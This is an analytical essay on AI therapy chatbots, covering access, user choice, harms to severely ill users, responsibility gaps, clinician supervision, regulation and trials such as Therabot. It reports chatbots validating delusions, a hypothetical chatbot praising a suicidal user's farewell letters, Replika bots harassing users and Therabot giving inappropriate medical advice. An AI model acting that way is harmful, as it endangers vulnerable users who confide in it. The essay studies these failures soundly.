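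The result depends heavily on how well the chatbot works. If *c* is the share of its users who improve and *s* is the number of clients who switch, the chatbot breaks even when 700(*c* − 0.20) = *s*(0.50 − *c*). At an improvement rate of 22%, the gain is gone once 50 clients switch. At 30%, all 300 could switch and the population would still be slightly better off. The amount of switching a health system can tolerate therefore depends on an improvement of a few percentage points over no treatment, which a small trial could easily miss.

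This arithmetic holds only if nobody takes the place of a client who leaves therapy. If, as Colby assumes, need always exceeds supply, someone from the waiting list should take that place. Then 300 people are still in therapy and 325 still improve. Switching might even do good if the people who leave are mildly depressed and the people who replace them are very ill.

People waiting for a therapist lose out if the places freed by users of therapy software disappear. A clinic may cut posts because software is cheaper, or an insurer may stop paying for therapists. Even if the places remain, the people still waiting may be unable to afford them. The argument from access therefore depends at least as much on what clinics and insurers do as on what users do.

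Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who led the work on the fourth edition of the American diagnostic manual, predicts in *Warning* (2025) that most healthier patients will gradually choose chatbots for their convenience and low cost, and that therapists "may soon be priced out of most markets". He wants therapists to retrain for the severe and unusual cases that he thinks software handles badly. He says his predictions rest mostly on intuition and experience.

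Chatbots could also send people towards therapists. Purohit and Heuer interviewed a woman who had told ChatGPT that she was very low and found its suggestion to call her doctor "actually very helpful". In the invented population, moving a person from the chatbot to a therapist adds as much benefit as the opposite move removes, but only if a therapist is available.

### Second-class care for the poor

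Critics fear that software will replace human therapists for everyone except people with money. Atkinson (2024), in *Machina ex deo*, a critique of talking therapy in Britain's National Health Service, expects machines to conduct most people's therapy within a few years, mainly for the benefit of big data companies. Jurblum and Selzer (2024), in *Potential promises and perils of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, suggest that AI therapy could improve distributive justice, the fair sharing of benefits and burdens, by reaching people whom cost and staff shortages now exclude. They add that it could do serious harm if companies released it without proper quality control.

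Both could be right, because they have different policies in mind. Suppose the 300 people with therapists are the ones who can pay. Before the chatbot, half of them improve, compared with a fifth of the others, a gap of 30 percentage points. The chatbot narrows the gap to 25. Taking it away because richer people have something better would widen the gap again and help nobody.

Now suppose that 140 of the 300 are public patients, and the health service moves them to the chatbot to save money. Their chance of improving falls by half, while the paying patients notice no change. The public patients are getting second-class care and could fairly complain. An official who looked only at the total would miss this, because 290 people improve, as many as before.

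The official might answer that the savings will pay for other treatment. If they do, the people who receive that treatment should be counted too. If the savings go into general funds, the official is using the access argument to defend a cut. Anyone who supports chatbots because too few people can see a therapist should object to using them to employ fewer therapists.

### Counting the harms

In *Beyond Doomsday Fears*, the philosophers Şerife Tekin and Megan Delehanty (2026) set out a framework for assessing the harms of AI psychotherapy. According to Ranisch and Meier, Tekin and Delehanty begin, as Colby did, with the lack of access to care, and they judge harm largely by outcomes. But they worry that people may come to depend on a therapist who is always available, and they suspect that chatbots will do the job worse because they cannot reflect on themselves. Ranisch and Meier infer that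 they would drop their objection if chatbots built strong therapeutic alliances. Tekin and Delehanty therefore accept something like Colby's test but doubt that chatbots pass it.

Abu Ghanem and Greenbaum value the framework but think it compares chatbots with competent therapists whom many people cannot see. This reply works well against the point about self-reflection, since people waiting for treatment have no therapist to do that reflecting either. It works less well against the point about dependence, because using a chatbot can create a dependence that waiting for treatment does not. Comparing a chatbot with no treatment makes some of its faults matter less, but it doesn't reduce the harms that only a chatbot can cause.

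Constant availability may be a fault. whitmanic, a part-time therapist who admits an interest in the answer, makes this case in *The hard problem of AI therapy*. The core of the argument, as excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why even 'perfect' AI therapy may be structurally doomed* (2026), is that therapy takes place within limits, typically one session of 45 or 50 minutes a week. Software that anyone can use at any hour has no such limits. Colby counted round-the-clock access as a benefit, but if the limits are part of what makes therapy work, extra hours may add little or do harm. A company could test this hypothesis by restricting some users to a weekly session, but those users would lose the late-night access that people value.

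The larger difficulty is that nobody can yet make the comparison that Abu Ghanem and Greenbaum propose. A report in Psychiatric Times (2025) collected examples of harm from chatbots, and its writers knew of no systematic monitoring or research on the subject. Such examples show that chatbots can do harm, but they don't give a rate to compare with the harm of going untreated. To apply the comparative standard, a regulator would first have to make companies count cases of harm.

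### Choosing one's own support

Most adults deal with distress in ways that no trial has tested. They pray, go running or ring a sister, and nobody asks them to prove that a therapist would not have worked better. The argument from choice extends this freedom to the use of chatbots. A competent adult may decide how to handle her own troubles if she understands what she is choosing and harms nobody else. The fact that something else would help more is not a good enough reason to stop her.

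The argument from choice can conflict with Colby's argument from results. The argument from choice would protect a woman who likes talking to a chatbot that does nothing for her symptoms. Colby's argument could support a clinic that assigned a chatbot to a man who hated it, as long as patients like him tended to improve. The argument from choice would support the man's objection, and it gives little support to a clinic whose only alternative to the chatbot is no treatment. It also does not justify companies in misleading users.

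Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people in the UK who used LLMs for support and reported diagnoses such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. Sixteen of them used LLMs for support at least once a day. Many valued getting an immediate reply late at night or during a months-long wait for treatment. One man could raise sexual anxiety with Microsoft's Copilot, although he found it hard to discuss even with a doctor. Others liked typing at their own pace, or used the software to break a spiral of worry into steps. A man who remembered his therapist as "a bloody cold fish" preferred ChatGPT because it was friendlier.

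Many participants would want a person rather than AI if they were suicidal or traumatised, and some said the same of complicated social problems. Several found conversations with AI shallow compared with seeing a therapist who came to know them over time. When one man's counsellor was unhappy that he used AI, he told her it was his choice, and that he was still going to counselling and taking his medication. Participants wanted safeguards and clear routes to human help, and opposed a ban.

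These participants provide close to ideal evidence for the argument from choice, but their experience of therapy is a reason for caution. All 20 had been in therapy, and many drew on it to judge what a chatbot was good for. One thought that only people who had had therapy should consult ChatGPT. But the argument from access is mostly about people who have never had a therapist. The people with the strongest claim to a chatbot on grounds of need may therefore be the least prepared to use one as carefully as these participants did.

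Purohit and Heuer question how much control even their own participants had. A user can steer a conversation away from a painful subject that a therapist might see she needs to discuss. None of the participants mentioned that a chatbot might give them false information. Few said much about privacy, although Burley and colleagues cite a 2023 Mozilla Foundation review in which only two of 27 popular mental health apps met the foundation's privacy and security standards. People can't weigh a risk that hasn't occurred to them, and some may accept poor terms because they have no better option.

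Defenders of choice can accept all this and still oppose a ban. The usual remedy for a competent adult who is ill informed is to inform them, and a ban would also take the chatbot from people who understand it well. This argument is weaker when the user's competence is in doubt. One participant said that a suicidal person may lack the insight to accept that they need more help than a chatbot can give.

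Clinicians are more hostile to therapeutic AI than these users are. *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* reports a survey of 766 clinicians in 30 countries. The 354 who added written comments broadly accepted AI for tasks such as record-keeping but appeared to reject it for direct therapeutic work. Their view deserves weight because they treat the sort of patients whom Purohit and Heuer left out, such as people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. But they also stand to lose work, and the survey relied on volunteers.

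In *Applicable Scenarios, Desired Features, and Risks of AI Psychotherapists in Depression Treatment*, participants mentioned wrong diagnosis more than any other risk, 165 times, compared with 47 for the lack of human interaction. Most of what they feared was that the treatment would go wrong, which fits the view that results should decide.

### Mild problems and severe ones

Frances thinks the results depend on who is using the chatbot. He reviewed recent chatbot therapy sessions and found all of them good and some brilliant. He considers chatbots useful for most users, who have everyday problems or milder disorders, but dangerous for people with psychosis, bipolar disorder, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. He says companies train chatbots mostly for mild anxiety and depression, where there is the most material and the biggest market. In more serious cases, a chatbot that tends to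 validate whatever its user believes can strengthen a delusion or encourage a dangerous impulse.

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025) argue in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* that a reply suitable for typical users may be dangerous for psychiatric patients. Suppose a user types that she has hardly slept for four days and has never had so many ideas. Encouragement might suit her if she is a student finishing a project, but if she has bipolar disorder, her message can be a sign of mania. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* similarly suggests that an LLM's inaccuracies may matter little to people with mild or moderate symptoms but could harm those with serious conditions.

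None of this contradicts Colby, who asked only whether the device helps, but it does mean that an average can give the wrong answer. Suppose that 70 of the 700 untreated people in the invented population are severely ill, and that the chatbot cuts their rate of improvement from 20% to 10%. If 168 of the other 630 improve, the overall rate is still 25%, and the chatbot would look like a success in a trial that reported only the average. Yet seven fewer severely ill people would improve than with no treatment. Keeping the chatbot away from those 70 would raise the gain from 35 improvements to 42. Counting improvements also gives every outcome the same weight, though no one would say that one person's better mood makes up for another's suicide.

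Limiting chatbots to people with milder problems would be hard in practice, although it is the obvious answer and Purohit and Heuer's participants drew much the same line for themselves. Frances doubts that warnings will keep the wrong people away, and someone who starts using a chatbot for ordinary worries may become suicidal months later. Purohit and Heuer argue that trained clinicians should judge how serious a problem is, because people in distress can't be expected to do so reliably. But if everyone had to see a clinician before using a chatbot, the shortage of clinicians that Colby wanted to get around would return. Screening by software would cost far less, but it would miss some people who hide how ill they are or don't know it, and someone would have to decide how many misses are acceptable.

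## The case that a named person must answer for the machine

When software screens out people who are too ill to use a chatbot, someone has chosen how many of them it may miss. Defenders of the third view want to know who made that choice and whether a user's family could reach them if the software missed that user. They agree with Colby that a chatbot may do people good, and they draw on care ethics to argue that a vulnerable person needs someone who can answer for her care. They would therefore allow therapeutic chatbots if an identifiable person or body takes responsibility for the user.

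Scholars disagree about who should answer for the machine. Herbener, Klincewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Discussion of Strategies and Ramifications of Implementing Conversational Agents*, prefer to keep a clinician in charge and give the chatbot part of the work. Palmer and Schwan (2025), in *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots*, want independent auditors to check the apps that people use without a clinician. The legal scholar Tavory (2024), in *Regulating AI in Mental Health*, would give companies duties much like a therapist's. All of them must answer an older argument that, once a machine learns, perhaps nobody deserves blame for what it does.

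### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) began with things that do not learn. If a man uses a candle properly and burns down his house, people blame him, because everyone knows what a burning candle does. If the candle explodes, they blame the manufacturer, because no ordinary user could have expected it. An operating manual divides responsibility the same way. It describes how the machine will behave, and the operator accepts responsibility for that behaviour by switching the machine on.

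Learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and was free to act differently because of them.
2. The lift's operator could not predict what it would do, since no manual could list its behaviour.
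3. The manufacturer could not predict it either, because the lift had changed its own program after installation.
4. Nobody else knew more or had more control.
5. Therefore nobody deserves blame for the missed meeting.

Testing does not solve the problem, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and engineers cannot look inside a neural network to see what it has learned. They can only feed it examples and watch the output. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* attributes a similar conclusion to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who would say that nobody is responsible when a self-driving car hits someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents a version of Matthias's claim that is easier to accept: the less people can control a technology, the less reasonable it is to blame them for what it does.

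Herbener and colleagues expect such gaps to arise often in therapy by chatbot, because even engineers struggle to explain why an LLM produced a particular reply. But the third step of the argument fits an LLM less well than it fits the lift. The lift rewrote its own program inside the building, whereas the numbers set during an LLM's training usually stay the same until the company releases an update. Nobody can predict each reply, because replies still vary with the conversation, anything the software has stored about the user and the random choice of tokens. But the company can test the same model its users will get, and the company decides when to change that model.

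Matthias also allows more responsibility than his conclusion suggests. In a footnote, he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He also describes a program that looks for lung cancer in tissue samples. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. He thinks they did the best they could and deserve no blame for the errors that remain. Still, they chose which kind of error would be common. The designers of a chatbot make a similar choice when they set how readily it brings in a person.

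Herbener and colleagues narrow the problem further with a definition borrowed from the philosopher Peter Königs. A responsibility gap exists only if nobody is responsible for the harm and the machine's autonomy is the reason. Suppose a company's software flagged a dangerous message at night and nobody was on duty to read it. The resulting harm would come from a staffing decision that somebody made, so there would be no responsibility gap.

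### Blame, prevention and repair

Matthias counts a person as responsible if she should be able to explain what she intended, or if others may rightly resent or praise her for what she did. He applies the same test of knowledge and control in both cases. But people use "responsible" in at least three senses, and the test does not suit all of them.

Blame concerns a harm that has already happened, and it requires roughly what Matthias says it requires. The duty to prevent harm exists beforehand. A lifeguard has it while everyone is swimming safely, and it obliges her to find out things she does not yet know. The duty to explain and repair begins after the harm, but it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. If a child's ball breaks a neighbour's window, the parent explains what happened and pays for the glass, even if no reasonable parent could have prevented it.

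People can take on the last two duties in advance, by accepting a job or signing a contract. This is the best answer defenders of the third view have to Matthias. Naming a person beforehand gives the family someone to ask and gives that person a reason to look for problems before they cause harm, though it cannot make her guilty of something nobody could foresee. Herbener and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that manufacturers should state clearly, with backing in law, who is responsible if their software harms a patient.

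The named person also needs some power. A press officer can explain and apologise on behalf of a company, but she cannot change the product or authorise compensation. If the company names only her, the family can get an explanation and an apology from her but little else.

### A missed warning

Suppose a woman with depression uses a chatbot app that her psychologist prescribed for the days between sessions. The app company rents its LLM from a larger developer. One night the woman types that she has written a letter to each of her children and that they will soon be better off. The chatbot praises her for putting her love into words and suggests a breathing exercise. Nobody contacts her, and by morning she is in hospital after a suicide attempt.

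| Party | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | LLMs can miss indirect signs of danger; nothing about this woman | Training, testing and the terms on which it rents out the model |
| App company | Some users with depression will become suicidal; her message, which passed through its servers | Whether software looks for danger, who gets an alert and whether anyone is on duty |
| Psychologist | Her history; not the message, unless the app passes it on | Whether to prescribe the app and what safety plan to agree; not the reply |
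| User | What she meant; perhaps not that nobody was reading | What she typed, though her state of mind limited how freely she could act |
| Chatbot | Her words as input, with no understanding that would make it a fit subject for blame | No capacity to weigh reasons, accept a penalty or make amends |

The chatbot is the easiest to rule out, since it cannot bear blame or make amends. The woman is the next easiest, because her illness had damaged the judgement she would have needed to ring a crisis line. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists* likewise emphasises makers' accountability rather than users' behaviour.

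The psychologist never saw the message, so she does not deserve blame for failing to answer it. But before prescribing the app, she could have asked what happens when a patient discloses danger at night. If she did not ask, she neglected a duty to prevent harm and may deserve blame for that. If she asked and the company misled her, the fault lies mainly with the company.

The developer knew about a general weakness and could have reduced it or warned its customers. How much blame it deserves depends on whether it did. The app company is in a worse position because it had the message and could have sent it to a person. It could not have predicted this exact reply, but it could have predicted similar ones. Suppose it has 200,000 users, that one in 1,000 sends a message like hers each month, and that its software misses 5% of those messages. The company should then expect ten misses a month,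 and it can put someone on duty without knowing which users will be affected.

Suppose the company had tested the software thoroughly and trained the staff working that night, and her message still went unnoticed because it mentioned only letters and love. Perhaps nobody deserves blame, since a tired human therapist might have missed it too. The company would still have to find out what happened, tell her and her family, and change whatever it could.

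The case also shows that responsibility can disappear when knowledge is divided between organisations. The psychologist had the woman's history, the app company had her message, and the developer knew how an LLM can misread such messages. Anyone with all three would probably have acted, so the harm came partly from this division, which has little to do with machine learning. Hospitals have the same problem when a patient moves between wards, and they deal with it by making one clinician responsible for the handover.

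### Chatbots as interactive fiction

What a company owes the user is harder to settle when the chatbot plays a character. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with novelists and makers of video games. It starts from the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that fiction is a game of make-believe with props. Children can use a cup as a stethoscope, and readers can use the text of a novel to imagine a prince with epilepsy. In a conversation with a chatbot, the prop is the text on the screen, which the user helps to create.

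People can know that a chatbot is software and still be deeply affected by it. They are no more deluded than someone who cries at a film. One woman, Ayrin, set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo and said that she did not believe he was real, but that his effects on her life were.

The title refers to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero kills himself. After it appeared in 1774, people reported suicides among young men who had identified with him. Goethe had complete control over the book until publication and almost none afterwards. Game developers share control with their players, but they can watch how people play and release corrections. Riot Games, for example, used data from *League of Legends* to detect and discourage abusive behaviour. An AI company has less control than a novelist or a game developer over the words its users will read, so it might seem to have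 the least responsibility.

Voinea and colleagues conclude the opposite. They argue that people are responsible for a harm if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps against it. AI companies can monitor individual conversations, notice general patterns of harm and change the product at any time, whereas Goethe could do nothing similar once a reader had his book. When Replika's chatbots sexually harassed users, for example, its maker updated them to reduce erotic role-play.

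They add that companies deliberately make it harder to separate the fiction from real life. A novel has chapters and a last page, whereas a companion chatbot remembers the user, appears in what looks like an ordinary messaging app and may tell her it missed her yesterday. They want companies to remind users that the character is fictional, show them how long they spend with it, and limit its memory and its use of the first person. If a chatbot keeps causing serious harm despite these measures, they think the company may have to withdraw it.

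The comparison fits Leo better than it fits the app in the missed-warning case. The woman in that case was telling the truth about herself and wanted help, rather than playing, and reminding her that the therapist was fictional would not have made her safer. The conclusion Voinea and colleagues reach does not depend on the comparison, because it rests on what companies can foresee and change.

If responsibility depends on foresight, though, a company may prefer not to monitor conversations, because what it learns could make it more responsible. Voinea and colleagues can reply that a prudent company would foresee some harms from the design alone, so ignorance is no excuse for those. They concede that automated monitoring struggles with idioms and context. It might miss the meaning of a message about letters to one's children, for example.

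### Putting a clinician in charge

A clinician who knows the patient might notice something a chatbot misses. Herbener and colleagues distinguish software that replaces a therapist from blended care, in which patient and therapist decide together what to do in person and what to leave to the software. They think health services should avoid full replacement unless there is no alternative, at least until better rules exist. In blended care, a chatbot might lead exercises between sessions or record symptoms, and the therapist would remain responsible for the treatment.

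This arrangement has drawbacks for the patient. She may feel watched, because her therapist can check how often she used the chatbot and perhaps read what she wrote. If she expects the software to report dangerous statements, she may stop making them. Transcripts also leave out tone of voice and body language, which therapists use to judge risk. She may also come to prefer the chatbot's advice without telling her therapist.

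Liljedahl, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Possible Role and Function of AI Conversational Agents in Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, asked 17 psychologists in Swedish public clinics how they would feel about working with a chatbot in dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT). DBT treats borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions and relationships and a high risk of suicide. Patients see a therapist, attend classes in coping skills and can usually phone for coaching in a crisis. Therapists also meet as a team to support one another, so they are used to sharing responsibility.

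Many of the psychologists liked the idea of help with phone coaching, especially at night. They were much more cautious about giving up responsibility. One said that treatment "fundamentally needs to be connected to a responsible clinician", someone who notices when a session has gone badly and repairs it. Another thought it would be hard to hand over suicide assessments, because they depend on tone of voice, knowledge of the patient and experience of similar situations. A third said, "You still need a person who can check what it says". One psychologist wondered about asking an AI for advice on an urgent suicide assessment when the team's supervisor was unavailable, but immediately doubted whether anyone should trust the answer.

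DBT gives a specific reason for wanting a supervisor who knows the patient. For a patient who cannot yet get through an urge to harm herself without support, calling for help is progress. For another, repeatedly calling for reassurance that nothing bad will happen keeps the anxiety going. Both might use the same words, and the same comforting reply would help the first patient and hold back the second. Liljedahl and colleagues call this difficulty "AI functional ambiguity". If they are right, someone who reads transcripts without knowing the patients could catch an obvious emergency but often could not tell whether a reply was good treatment.

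None of the psychologists tried a chatbot for the study, and four of the 17 never used conversational AI at all. The lead researcher practises DBT and is developing his own chatbot, and the psychologists were asked directly about responsibility. Their answers are good evidence of what conscientious clinicians would want before agreeing to supervise a chatbot. The interviews do not address whether their supervision would prevent harm.

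### The moral crumple zone

Supervisors also have reason to worry, because they may be blamed when an automated system fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a human who absorbs this blame a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside from the full force. She and Tim Hwang studied lawsuits over aircraft autopilots. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* (Kimani, 2026) summarises their work as showing that courts and the public still focused on the nearest human, even though people and machines had come to share control of the aircraft. Kimani expects clinicians, such as a nurse who only reviews an AI system's decisions, to end up in the same position.

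Aldhalimi (2026) notes in *Governing AI for Mental Health* that hospitals in the United States usually choose the software clinicians use, that clinicians rarely get training in it, and that some may not know which AI tools their electronic records contain. Some states nevertheless hold the clinician responsible for AI used in treatment. A psychologist in that position has a duty to prevent harm but lacks the means to do so.

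Defenders of supervision can agree that a supervisor needs the time, information and authority that Kimani asks for, and add that she should answer only for what she can control. In the case of the missed warning, the psychologist would be responsible if she ignored an alert, and the company would be responsible if it never sent one. A hospital that cannot give a supervisor what she needs should instead name the manager who bought the software as the person responsible.

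Even a supervisor with real power may not be doing what care ethicists want. Kimani thinks AI turns responsibility for a patient into oversight of a system. A psychologist who spends her day clearing alerts from 300 people is accountable for them, but she may hardly know any of them. Under the third view, patients can have someone to complain to and still get little attention.

### Whether supervision can scale

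There may also be too few supervisors. Matthias considered having an expert check every diagnosis that his cancer program made, but rejected the idea in a footnote because the program was meant for places with no expert. If an expert were available wherever the machine was used, nobody would need the machine. The same objection applies to chatbots, which appeal mainly because therapists are scarce.

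According to PHTI, an American institute that assesses health technology, more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal thoughts in conversations with ChatGPT. If clinicians spent 15 minutes on each of a million people, the work would take 250,000 hours a week, or about 7,000 clinicians working 35 hours each. A very large company could perhaps pay for that, but it would take those clinicians away from other patients. If the software also raised nine false alarms for every real case, the company would need about 71,000 clinicians.

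A person can answer for a chatbot without reading every conversation, just as a hospital's chief pharmacist answers for the drugs on every ward without checking each pill. The pharmacist sets procedures, inspects samples and investigates errors. A clinical director at a chatbot company could do the same, with a smaller staff to handle the most urgent alerts. This would provide a named person who can explain and repair errors, but it would not give each user a clinician who knows her, which the Swedish psychologists thought difficult cases require. So this kind of supervision probably suits mild problems better than severe ones, and it still depends on how well the software identifies urgent alerts.

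### People who have no clinician

Most people who use chatbots for support have no clinician involved. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* points out that this everyday use complicates regulating a product by its "intended use". Strict rules for clinics do not help these users and could create more of them because, as Aldhalimi notes, a patient can leave the clinic and talk to an unregulated chatbot at home.

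Palmer and Schwan call a related effect the "funneling problem". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence for apps that treat psychiatric disorders, but makes them available only on prescription, alongside conventional treatment. The best apps therefore go to people who already had a therapist, while people who cannot get to a clinician turn to products that nobody has checked. One such app claims to treat trauma and addiction by having users tap on "energy meridians".

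Palmer and Schwan think a regulator should preserve easy access, protect users from a wide range of risks and accept that people are already treating themselves with software. Leaving everything to the market fails to provide that protection, because users can adjust some chatbots until they get a therapist who never disagrees, which they compare to "asking a conspiracy theorist to choose their own fact checkers". By January 2024, the website Character.ai had 475 chatbots whose descriptions included a word like "therapist" or "psychologist". One of them, called "Psychologist", had received more than 18 million messages in about two months.

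In their view, the threat of lawsuits would not be enough to keep companies careful. Few people will sue over a cheap app, and a large company can outlast those who do. If a treatment helps 70% of users, someone in the other 30% will find it hard to prove that the app was at fault. A profitable company may also treat penalties as a cost of doing business. These are reasons to focus more on preventing harm than on assigning blame afterwards.

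Requiring every app to pass strict trials would raise costs and push companies towards common conditions and patients who can pay. Regulators would also have to decide whether an app that promises calm through prayer counts as mental health care. Palmer and Schwan therefore suggest a voluntary certificate of safety and effectiveness for apps sold without a prescription, together with stricter data protection, accessible diagnostic tools, continuous monitoring and independent audits. In Kusterbeck's *Growing Ethical Concerns Surround AI Therapy Chatbots* (2025), Palmer says that one thing to check is whether an app connects a suicidal user with a live person.

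The proposal is sensible, but it would not give each user a named person who answers for the machine. The certifying body would answer for its standard, and the company for meeting it. Because the certificate is voluntary, the makers of the worst apps could choose not to apply, and companies that make no therapeutic claims for their general-purpose assistants would have little reason to. The FDA has started to look for its own compromise. *The TEMPO program and the future of digital mental health regulation* (Parks and Shick, 2026) describes a pilot scheme in which companies can sell a device before getting authorisation if they run a formal system for managing its quality.

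*Governance of Direct-to-User Digital Mental Health Tools* makes the opposite objection. It treats users as autonomous people managing their own lives, and recommends transparency over paternalism. This fits the argument from choice, and may be enough for a meditation app. But transparency informs people before they choose a tool, and a clear label provides no investigation or compensation after a chatbot has missed a warning.

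### A company's duties to the people who confide in it

Tavory opens with a message that a mental health chatbot sent over WhatsApp to a user it called Rachel. The message thanked her for the privilege of supporting her, apologised, and said the service would continue only as a paid one from 18 May. A therapist who dropped a client like this would have broken a professional duty, but no such duty applied here because the company's disclaimer said the chatbot was not a therapist.

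Tavory argues that most guidelines for AI protect users as separate individuals with rights to privacy, fairness and information, but offer little guidance on what happens when someone grows attached to the software. She uses Joan Tronto's elements of care to work out what developers should do. They should learn what their users need and which of those needs the chatbot cannot meet, take responsibility for the result as long as the product is in use, watch for harm, and change the chatbot in response to how people react. Tavory adds a fifth element, "caring with", to the four that Kimani uses. It means that patients and clinicians should help to design the chatbot.

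A company therefore has a duty to keep confidences as a therapist does, and should not use a consent form to get permission to sell what people tell it. It should offer a way to reach a human when a conversation shows serious distress. Before closing or changing a service, it should plan an ending that takes users' state of mind into account. Tavory proposes that ethics committees like those in hospitals examine each product, though she admits critics may find this too optional and too dependent on the individual case.

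Two of these duties conflict. Tavory recommends that companies avoid storing information that identifies a user, if possible. But nobody can telephone a person in danger without knowing who she is. Companies could partly solve this by letting users name a contact in advance and keep the details on their own phones, so that the app could offer to call that person. The user would still have to agree at the time, and some people in danger would refuse.

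Tavory writes about chatbots that companies offer for mental health, and OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT is not one of them. That reply has some force against the full set of a therapist's duties, since nobody at the company agreed to treat anyone, but much less against the duty to prevent foreseeable harm. The figure of a million people a week comes from OpenAI's own analysis of its users' conversations, so the company knows about them. By Voinea and colleagues' standard, knowing this and being able to change the product is enough to make OpenAI responsible for taking reasonable precautions. It could at least name the person who decides how ChatGPT responds to someone in danger.

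## Whether chatbots relieve depression and anxiety

Clinical trials are needed to find out whether a chatbot passes Colby's test, and researchers have now run more than 20 randomised ones. Most were short, and the people who built the chatbot often ran the trial too. Some chatbots seem to ease mild or moderate depression for a few weeks, compared with no treatment. The evidence that they ease anxiety is weaker, and nobody has shown that a chatbot works as well as a therapist.

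### How researchers measure improvement

Researchers usually measure depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which people rate nine symptoms for a total between 0 and 27. The GAD-7 does the same for anxiety, with a top score of 21. Because trials use different questionnaires, researchers convert the results to an effect size, *d*:

*d* = (average score of the comparison group − average score of the treated group) / standard deviation

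The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. Suppose the comparison group ends a trial with an average of 14 on the PHQ-9, the treated group averages 10, and the standard deviation is 5. Then *d* is 4/5, or 0.8. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person has milder symptoms than about 79% of the comparison group. With a useless treatment that figure would be 50%, and with a *d* of 0.2 it would be 58%. Some papers report *g*, a nearly identical number that corrects for small samples.

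### Why the comparison group matters

People tend to look for help when they feel worst, so many of them would feel better a month later whatever they did, which makes before-and-after figures hard to interpret. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed about 300 adults who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI, where Hull and Zhang work. Symptoms fell by roughly 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations, but there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how much of the fall was due to the chatbot.

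People who stop using a chatbot also tend to be missing from the results. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, studied 348 active users of Clare, a chatbot that people can phone or text. Only 53 met the criteria for the four-week analysis and 21 for the eight-week one. Those who remained reported less distress at four weeks, but people whom Clare had not helped were probably more likely to leave. Schäfer and colleagues say the changes cannot be attributed to Clare.

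Random assignment to a comparison group accounts for natural recovery, because both groups should recover naturally at the same rate. The cheapest comparison is a waitlist control, a group that receives no treatment until the trial ends. This comparison tends to make the treatment look more effective than it is. People who get the treatment expect to improve, which can by itself change how they fill in a questionnaire. People on the waitlist know that help is coming, so they may put off looking for it elsewhere, and some are disappointed at having to wait. The treated group can therefore report better results even if nothing specific to the treatment helps.

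A Swedish trial of an online CBT course for social anxiety, an intense fear of being judged by other people, shows how much results can depend on the comparison group. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) put 43 people on a waiting list, had 44 work through the nine-week course alone, and gave another 176 the course plus written feedback about once a week from either a human or an LLM. People who took the course in any form ended up 1.23 standard deviations better off than those who waited, but those who received feedback did no better than those who worked alone.

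If Hlynsson and colleagues had compared the AI feedback only with the waiting list, its effect would have seemed enormous, although the course may have produced nearly all of it. They may have missed a modest benefit from feedback, since only 20 of the 44 people working alone supplied final scores.

A chatbot that works better than being on a waiting list still matters to someone who would otherwise get nothing. But a workbook costs almost nothing to hand out, so a health service considering buying a chatbot should also ask whether it works better than a workbook.

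### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial of an LLM chatbot, reported in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025), compared Therabot with a waitlist. The Dartmouth College laboratory that had been developing Therabot since 2019 ran the trial, and the college funded it. The team advertised on Meta's platforms and recruited 210 adults who had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or who were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on the waitlist. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

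Across the two assessments, effect sizes ranged from 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating-disorder symptoms. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports average reductions of 51%, 31% and 19%, respectively. Those percentages measure change from Therabot users' own earlier scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway.

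On average, people sent Therabot 260 messages and spent a little over six hours on it, about as long as eight therapy sessions. They rated their therapeutic alliance with it at 3.59 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the ratings outpatients give human therapists, though what such a score means for software is debatable.

Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, called the results comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy with outpatient providers". The trial cannot show this, because nobody in it was assigned to a therapist. He was comparing Therabot with results from other studies, which had different patients and often different comparison groups. In the Swedish trial, people who took an online course with no therapist improved more than people on a waiting list, by an even larger margin than Therabot users had. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active comparison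 group and another that compares Therabot with the same amount of in-person therapy.

The trial tested Therabot with staff supervising it. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and they corrected Therabot 13 times after inappropriate replies, some of which gave medical advice. If a million people used the chatbot, staff would have to step in over safety concerns about 140,000 times over a similar period at the same rate. A company that released Therabot without those staff would be selling something the trial did not test. Michael Heinz, who led the study, said that no generative AI was ready to work "fully autonomously" in mental health.

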